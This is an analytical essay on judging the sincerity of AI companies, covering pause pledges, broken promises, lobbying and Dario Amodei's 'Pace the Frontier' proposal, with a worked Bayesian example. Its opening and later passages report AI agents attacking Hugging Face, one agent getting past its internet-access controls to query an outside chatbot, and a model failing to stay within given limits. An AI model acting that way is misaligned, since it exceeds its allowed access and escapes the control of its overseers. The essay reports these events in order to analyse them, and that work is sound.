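OpenAI gave up time by pausing training. On 18 August 2026, a month after it learned that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, it announced that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After an agent got past the controls on its internet access on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot, OpenAI said it would pause nearly all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. Later that month, according to Reuters, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had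 shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given in internal tests.

These delays were expensive for a company that was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion. But a company with no fear of extinction would also have had good reasons to pause. Senators were asking about the Hugging Face attack, another attack could have brought ruinous lawsuits, and businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. If, say, 90 per cent of worried companies and 70 per cent of unworried ones would have paused after such incidents, a worried company was only about 1.3 times as likely to pause. The pause would have been better evidence of worry if OpenAI had started it before anything went wrong, or had let outsiders confirm that the training had stopped.

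The pauses count against the claim that OpenAI will always put speed first. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, so an analyst can compare what it does next with that condition.

### Promises kept and broken

No incident forced Anthropic to make its best-known promise or to drop it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. It dropped that pledge in a new version on 24 February 2026, two days before Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that stopping while rivals raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. The policy instead requires the company to publish safety plans and risk reports.

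The two decisions put different things at risk, so they are less contradictory than they look. The Pentagon dispute threatened some of Anthropic's revenue, whereas a long pause could have left it no longer among the leading developers. Its leaders were apparently willing to lose money for a principle but not to fall behind. This fits Amodei's argument that a careful company does good only by staying near the front, but it also fits a simple wish to win.

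The pledge had helped Anthropic reassure governments and attract cautious recruits for over two years. A promise is a credible signal only if breaking it has serious consequences for whoever made it, and Anthropic had kept the right to rewrite this one. The pledge was therefore less credible than many readers realised in 2023.

OpenAI broke a promise about computing power. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much cleverer than people, and promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune's sources said OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never came close to providing the 20 per cent.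 OpenAI broke up the team and said it was spreading the work across the company. It could also argue that it still had three years to deliver.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20 per cent of OpenAI's 2023 computing power. If OpenAI's total grew tenfold, that share would fall to 2 per cent. Competition is a poor excuse for breaking the promise, since keeping it would soon have used only a small share of OpenAI's capacity.

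People tend to remember the promises that fit their view of a company, so a systematic count is more useful. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked 16 companies against eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every item, agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

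| Company | Items met (per cent) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83 |
| Anthropic | 80 |
| Google | 77 |
| Microsoft | 73 |
| Amazon, Meta | 67 each |
| IBM | 53 |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50 each |
| Cohere | 43 |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37 each |
| Apple | 13 |

The companies' average score was about 53 per cent. They did worst on protecting their models from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. All 16 reported what their models can do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share private information with the government, and no company met the item on helping citizens understand AI. This is roughly what we would expect if companies keep only the promises that are profitable.

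But a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish anything, and the companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their models. Some of the high marks are too generous. Companies got an automatic pass on labelling AI-generated images and audio if they made none, and Meta got credit for protecting children even though encryption on its platforms prevents abuse from being detected. Apple signed in July 2024, so it had only five months to meet the commitments. The table is a better measure of how well companies document their compliance than of how honest they are. OpenAI, for example, came first despite what had happened to its superalignment team.

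A company that breaks a promise may have meant it at the time. Suppose a developer promises to pause, expecting this to cost $1 billion, which it is willing to pay. Three years later it has more rivals, and pausing would cost $20 billion and let a less careful company take the lead. If its leaders then break the promise, they were overconfident or weak, but they didn't lie when they made it.

How much a broken pledge reveals depends heavily on what rivals are doing. While rivals are racing, perhaps 80 per cent of sincere companies would drop such a pledge and 95 per cent of insincere ones, so an insincere company is only about 1.2 times as likely to drop it. If every rival had agreed to stop and inspectors could check, perhaps 10 per cent of sincere companies would still drop the pledge, but 80 per cent of insincere ones would, because they could then race alone. An insincere company would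 then be eight times as likely as a sincere one to break its pledge.

Nobody has yet created those conditions, so the February decision is weak evidence that Anthropic lied in 2023. It is much better evidence that voluntary pledges are unreliable under competition. When a company blames competition, its lobbying can show whether it wants the law to bind its competitors too.

### Public calls for rules, and lobbying

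In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate to require licences for the most powerful AI. A month later, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften its AI Act. In 2022 the company had told officials that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not in itself a high-risk system. The European Parliament's draft did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. OpenAI replied that it had given its views at officials' request and supported the EU's aim. The two positions are compatible, since a company can want licences for future models and light rules for GPT-3. But OpenAI was privately opposing rules that were about to apply to it while publicly asking for ones that were still a long way off.

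California's safety bill SB-1047 tested several companies in 2024. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should be federal and that the bill would drive engineers out of the state. Anthropic first asked for changes, including an end to the state's power to act before a disaster had happened. After lawmakers made many of those changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk had already called for restraint by signing the pause letter, and he supported the bill although it would have applied to xAI and could have hurt his own interests.

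A year later Anthropic (2025) endorsed a milder Californian law, SB 53, saying that it preferred federal rules but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Amodei had also opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, calling it "far too blunt an instrument", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

By then the industry was funding election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports light federal rules in place of differing state ones, raised more than $125 million in 2025 from donors including Greg Brockman, his wife Anna and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. In Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, a strategist for the fund says it backs "pro-innovation candidates" who see the need for a national framework. Its rival, Public First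 Action, supports stricter oversight and had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the primary in June. In November, 10 of Public First's 17 candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, though many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. After the Bores race, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that the company's president, Brockman, cancelled a second gift of $25 million. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation that September, only months after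 Brockman had been funding opponents of strict rules. However, he was spending his own money, and "national regulation" can mean either strict rules or a weak law that replaces strict state ones.

These sums are large for politics but small for the donors. Brockman's $25 million is less than 0.1 per cent of his $30 billion stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic's $40 million is about 0.05 per cent of what it raised from its share sale, whereas Kokotajlo put most of his family's wealth at risk. Political spending also fails Spence's test because a bootlegger will pay for a law as readily as a Baptist will. Anthropic's gift shows that it wants regulation, but only the details of the rules it asks for can help to show why.

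Those details came out on 16 October 2026, when Politico reported that Anthropic was quietly showing members of Congress a draft federal bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and pay independent evaluators to examine them. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could intervene.

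The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic based the bill on a framework it had published in June (Anthropic, 2026). Bores quoted the framework's condition that Congress should not override the states unless federal law "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". He thinks the draft falls short of that standard, and even of some state laws. If he is right, Anthropic broke its own condition within four months, with no obvious need to compromise so early.

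Zvi concludes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic put its business before safety. He also collects objections from others. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety laws, says the bill would require a judge to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, but not the harm of leaving the model alone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies have offered. But he says it is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House, and he dislikes that evaluators wouldn't need licences, because they would compete to offer companies the least bothersome inspection.

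Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a point-by-point reply to critics from Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying. Cimino said lawmakers had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He said the thresholds came from California law, and that some members of Congress won't vote for a bill that leaves every state free to regulate. He wanted safeguards because the power to halt a model could be abused, but he agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He also promised to revise the section on state laws.

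Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse, though the worry is also convenient for it. The same administration had blacklisted the company in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks that June. Bullock notes that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit those powers if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly. So an honest company in Anthropic's position might have written much the same clause as a selfish one.

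David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture doesn't fit the draft bill well, because the bill applies to the most powerful models and its critics complain that it restrains Anthropic too little. The bill looks more like the work of a company that accepts inspection but wants to limit anyone's power to stop it. The missing licences matter because a company that chooses and pays its own inspector has accepted less oversight than it seems to.

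Newsquawk relayed a report that disagreements with Anthropic had put a Senate bill on hold. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic found the bill too strict or too weak unless the bill's text and the company's comments become public.

Cimino said the ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. He said it would look in the coming months at how the government could adjust the pace of the whole industry. Anthropic gave up its own pause because its rivals would not stop, so it has more reason to ask for a clause that could make all of them stop than for any other.

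## A worked example from the slowdown calls of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Four days later Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down, and his main rivals soon agreed. Critics called the affair a cartel, a Trojan horse and a hoax. It is a good exercise in judging motives because the evidence, which includes old statements, suspicious timing and real costs, doesn't all support the same answer.

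### Five days in September

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first". "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, adding that executives who choose sensible words for the press express fear in private.

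In a reply to Coxon, Evan Hubinger said that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic's staff "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added that today's models are not an extinction threat, and that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that people widely saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The marketing theory explains the part about killing all humans better than the part about having no plan, which an advertiser would presumably have cut.

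Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. In January he had called a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", and he gave two reasons for now wanting one. He wrote that since about the summer AI had been helping to build better AI, which was making progress drastically faster. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

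Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, particularly China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models available then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

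Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would let in evaluators too, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis also expressed support, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Musk and Amodei may not have been agreeing to the same thing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new abilities from the public. Amodei had asked for slower improvement, but a company that holds back finished models can keep improving the next ones just as fast.

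Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang refused to join the call. Huang's refusal suited his interest in selling chips. Zuckerberg's is harder to explain by self-interest, because Meta was behind the leaders and might have caught up while they waited.

### What the critics accused them of

David Sacks answered "go ahead" in a post on 13 September, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces with approval. He told Amodei and Altman that they had a duopoly on the most advanced AI and could slow down whenever they liked. He told them to "stop pretending" that they needed an antitrust exemption, or that METR, which Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, was independent of Anthropic. He also said their motives were not "purely altruistic", because customers want predictable models and a damaging cyberattack could bring huge lawsuits.

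Vice President JD Vance found it "a little bit weird" that companies were begging the government to regulate them, and said it looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Donald Trump called the talk of danger a "HOAX" designed to help China. Beijing called it fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports. Trump's and Beijing's accusations seem incompatible, since the same proposal would have to be a plot both to help China and to hold it back.

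According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, Trump also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The columnist thinks the economist George Stigler answered this question half a century ago, when he argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. That would be a reason to expect regulatory capture, but it would also mean that the rules would not bankrupt anyone.

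Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press (AP) that the companies seemed to want public favour and a say in their own safety rules, ABC News reported. The AP also mentioned the November elections and the coming share sales. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that everyone was discussing extinction again while armies were already using AI to kill people.

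Hardly any of these critics offered evidence that Amodei doesn't believe his warnings, and several took for granted that he does. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting him set the rules. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* concedes that he "may indeed have some benevolent intentions" but says his plan would greatly benefit Anthropic. Sacks, in his remark about altruism, accuses the companies of mixed motives. He comes closer to a cynical reading when he suggests the whole thing might be an "election-season psyop".

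Some people who fear AI more than Amodei does were also dissatisfied. Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China.

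### What the companies did next

In September TechRadar pointed out that none of the companies had named a model it would delay. Within weeks OpenAI reportedly shelved a release, but it did so because the model had failed internal tests. OpenAI also put off selling shares until after 2026 while it worked on safety, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. Anthropic went ahead with its own sale in November. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, takes this as a sign that Amodei's concern has limits.

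By October, Anthropic had let outsiders begin evaluating its latest model before release, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026). But Zvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November, when the shares had been trading for eleven days. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set "speed limits" to stop AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Zvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out.

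### Does Amodei believe the danger is grave?

In this example, the claim means that Amodei privately thinks there is at least a one in ten chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. It would still be true if his job had shaped that belief, but false if he privately thought the chance was one in a thousand and exaggerated for effect.

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 3 to 1 mean that something is three times as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of 75 per cent. The rule is

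odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

An analyst with several pieces of evidence multiplies by each ratio in turn. All the percentages in this table are invented to show the method, and she should replace them with her own.

| Evidence | Chance of it if he believes the danger is grave | Chance of it if he doesn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| He gave similar warnings before he had a company | 40% | 10% | 4 |
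| He made his call just before a share sale | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |
| He accepted commercial costs | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |

Amodei's debate in 2013 and his work on AI's risks in 2016, which he recalls in *Part 2*, came years before he co-founded Anthropic. The ratio is only 4 because he may have changed his mind since. An ambitious young researcher might also have taken up the subject because clever people were discussing it.

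The timing counts against Amodei. Anthropic had filed a draft prospectus in early June, and the months before a share sale are about the best time for a chief executive to seek attention. But he also had reasons to speak in September if he was worried, since the attack on Hugging Face was recent and Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million views. The table therefore gives a 30 per cent chance that he would speak then even if he meant what he said. He had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves far too slowly for AI, but that essay doesn't help his case much, because he published it in June, around the time of The Decoder's report on the draft filing.

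Anthropic has made real sacrifices, but they are hard to interpret. It lost government business for refusing the Pentagon, though that dispute wasn't about extinction. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to TechRadar, but its models had recently broken into other companies' systems, so a company unworried about extinction might well have done the same.

Amodei himself gives another reason to keep this ratio low. He says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then become interested in the practice. He tells this story to show how one company can improve an industry, but it also shows that acting responsibly helps Anthropic hire people, which offsets some of what it gives up.

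Suppose the analyst starts at even odds. Her calculation is

1 × 4 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 3,

so she ends at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. A more suspicious reader might start at 1 to 4, because he thinks that only one chief executive in five who talks like this means it. His odds become 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and he converts them to a probability by dividing by one more than the odds: 0.75 / 1.75 is about 43 per cent. The same evidence has tripled both readers' odds, but they still disagree, because they disagreed before they looked at it.

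In the AI Impacts survey, 51 per cent of researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more, so even odds are a reasonable starting point for a researcher we know nothing else about. An analyst who uses the survey to set the starting odds can't also cite it later as a reason to believe Amodei.

She should also check how much the answer depends on her guesses. Starting from even odds, she would reach 60 per cent if the ratio for the timing were 0.25 instead of 0.5, and 88 per cent if the ratio for the early warnings were 10 instead of 4. "Probably" is a fair summary of that range, and "76.3 per cent" would be too precise.

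### Counting each thing once

Multiplying ratios only works if each one measures what a piece of evidence adds to the evidence already counted.

Amodei's admirers would probably overcount the evidence if they gave his debate in 2013, his research in 2016 and his podcast interview in 2017 a ratio of 4 each. With the other two ratios, that would turn even odds into 48 to 1, or 98 per cent. Somebody who was worried in 2013 would quite likely still be talking about it in 2017, whatever he believes today. If the chance of the interview, given the debate, is 90 per cent for a man who still believes and 80 per cent for one who doesn't, the interview's ratio should be about 1.1.

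His critics can make the same mistake. They complain that he spoke before a share sale, before an election and straight after Coxon's posts had frightened everyone. All three complaints rest on the same fact, that he published in September. Counting each separately at 0.5 would bring the analyst who started at even odds down to 43 per cent.

The support of Altman, Musk and Hassabis adds almost no evidence about Amodei's motives, because they were all replying to the same essay within two days of it and none of them can know what he privately thinks. Coxon's remark that executives express fear in private is more useful, because he had worked among them and no longer had an employer to please. However, he didn't name Amodei, so the likelihood ratio for his remark should be only slightly above 1.

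Sacks also proposed judging the companies by whether they slow down by themselves. If they do, he wrote, they will earn goodwill, and if they don't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Slowing down alone would be good evidence of sincerity, but carrying on is only weak evidence against it, because most sincere companies would also carry on while their rivals raced. With a likelihood ratio of 0.84, for example, carrying on would lower the analyst's estimate from 75 per cent to 72.

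Sacks would reply that Amodei and Altman lead the field together and have both said they want to slow down, so each has less reason than usual to fear being overtaken. That is a good reason to expect more from them than from companies in a crowded race. Altman seems to accept part of this argument. The Times of Israel reports that he said OpenAI needn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety.

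### Is the plan meant to hold rivals back?

Amodei openly wants to hold some rivals back. He supports restrictions on the chips that China can buy and measures against *distillation*, in which a company trains its model on the answers of another company's model. The dispute is therefore about whether he has a hidden motive to hold back his American competitors, and the terms of the proposal are the best evidence for settling it.

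Those terms would bind the leading companies. The American Conservative quotes Amodei's call for regulation "that targets all US frontier AI companies", and Anthropic is one of them. The magazine makes the usual objection that only rich companies could afford to comply, but that depends on which companies the law covers.

Suppose Anthropic's best model scores 60 on a measure of capability and a smaller company's scores 50. If the law lets every company improve by at most 10 points a year, the smaller one will stay 10 points behind for as long as the law lasts. But if the limit applies only to the leader, and the smaller company can still gain 20 points a year, both will be at 70 after one year. A politician could describe either version as "pacing the frontier", though only the first protects Anthropic's lead.

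Amodei's claim that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI" could raise suspicion. He may only mean that no company would fall behind by being more careful than its rivals. But a company in fourth place might object to an arrangement that keeps every company in its current position.

His request for an antitrust waiver is poor evidence of either sincerity or collusion, because sincere companies and a cartel would both need one. Sacks is right that a company needs no waiver to slow down by itself, but an agreement between competitors to slow down together could be illegal, because a court might treat it as a restriction of output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that good intentions are unlikely to make such an agreement legal. The law firm adds that companies would run less legal risk if they shared safety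 research and each decided its own timetable.

The choice of evaluators is a better reason for concern. The American Conservative says that METR takes money from Open Philanthropy, which Amodei's brother-in-law, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded. It also reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that figure is right, the contract worries me more than the family tie, because Accenture could lose a lot of money by annoying the company it inspects.

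Karpf raises a separate problem with Amodei's comparison of his evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bankers listen to those supervisors because the government can punish a bank, but METR can't punish anyone. Writing the evaluators' role into law, as Amodei now proposes, would help if the government also chose the evaluators and could act on what they found.

Evaluators would still be useful even if nobody wanted to hamper anyone. As The New Indian Express points out, a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Nobody could enforce a speed limit on self-improving AI without evaluators inside the building.

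The plan also wouldn't stop companies from training new models or selling the ones they have. Amodei's first essay doesn't mention freely available models, according to The American Conservative, which suspects that they are Anthropic's most serious long-term competition. In November he added that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws, and that complying with a federal law should not protect AI companies from being sued. Both points fit poorly with the capture theory. Sacks had accused the companies of wanting an approval process to replace product liability. But Anthropic's own draft bill in October would have overridden some state laws, so Amodei may have been answering critics of that draft.

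A slowdown would cost Anthropic money too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* predicts that American companies would lose revenue, but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese ones. On balance, the terms are stronger evidence that Anthropic wants to slow down without losing its lead than that it wants to crush start-ups.

None of this depends much on whether Amodei is frightened. If he is, and he also thinks his rivals are careless, he may want to hamper them *because* he is frightened. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that he means to hold back American rivals if he believes the danger is grave, and a 50 per cent chance if he doesn't. The analyst who is 75 per cent sure of his belief should put the chance of that aim at

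0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 50 = 35 per cent.

The suspicious reader, who is only 43 per cent sure that Amodei believes his warnings, should put the chance that he wants to hamper his rivals at about 41 per cent. The two readers are 32 points apart on the first question but only 6 points apart on the second, so people who argue about his sincerity learn very little about his bill. They would learn more if Anthropic's lobbyists opposed an exemption for small firms. If half of the companies that wanted to hamper rivals would do that, compared with a tenth of the others, the likelihood ratio would be 5.

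### The same test for Coxon and Sacks

Coxon is effectively a pause advocate, since he has suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable. We weigh whether he believes AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and whether Sacks believes the companies' calls for regulation are an attempt at regulatory capture. The ratios are again invented, and the claim about each person starts at even odds.

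| Evidence | Amodei | Coxon | Sacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier record | 4 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Timing | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Costs accepted | 1.5 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final odds | 3 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.86 to 1 |
| Probability that he believes it | 75% | 80% | 46% |

Coxon was little known before September, so his earlier record is little evidence either way. September was a good month to resign for attention, and he got plenty of it. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and staff must stay for six before they own any of their shares, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Someone who was pretending could have waited two months, kept the shares and posted the same words just before the sale. His costs therefore get the highest ratio in the table.

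He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, which someone inventing a scandal would have left out. He may still exaggerate. He told CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction," because current models aren't clever enough. But according to TechRadar, he told the BBC that without a slowdown there was a strong chance "that we could all die in the immediate future". The two statements are compatible, since he expects models to improve quickly, but someone who heard only the first would have a very different idea of his views from someone who heard only the second.

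His sincerity alone doesn't prove what his former colleagues believe, though Hubinger's reply supports him on that.

Sacks had already accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, so his view has been consistent. But he was already a venture capitalist and a government official then, so unlike Amodei, he has no record from before he had an interest. He posted seven weeks before an election, when the administration he advises was under pressure to regulate AI, and he gave up nothing by posting. The final estimate of 46 per cent is close to the starting one, so the evidence barely helps us judge whether he believes what he says. It would be wrong to report the result as a finding that he is probably lying. He also admitted to Amodei and Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab," which is more candid than most accusations of this kind.

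The terms of Sacks's proposal deserve the same scrutiny as Amodei's. Sacks wants the two leading companies to slow down voluntarily, with no new regulator and no evaluators for the companies behind them. That would give smaller AI companies, the kind venture capitalists invest in, a chance to catch up. By the reasoning critics apply to Anthropic, his advice looks self-serving, though it might still be good.

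### Wording the verdict

A verdict should name the person and the claim, and say how confident the writer is. It should also keep what Amodei believes apart from what his proposal is for, so that readers can accept one half and reject the other. "Amodei's warnings are sincere" fails on both counts, and so does "it's all about the share sale". An analyst who accepted the illustrative figures might write this:

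There is about a three in four chance that Amodei believes AI could cause a catastrophe. The main evidence is that he gave similar warnings before he had a company, though a reader who distrusts chief executives could reasonably put the chance a little below half. His proposal openly aims to hold back Chinese companies. He is less likely than not to want it to hold back American ones too, but the evidence is thin. Whatever his motives, it is fair to object to Anthropic's part in choosing its own evaluators. Confidence in his sincerity would fall sharply if he had called the danger remote in private messages, or if Anthropic campaigned against a limit that bound every company equally. The suspicion that he wants to hold back American rivals would become much stronger if Anthropic's lobbyists opposed exemptions for small firms.
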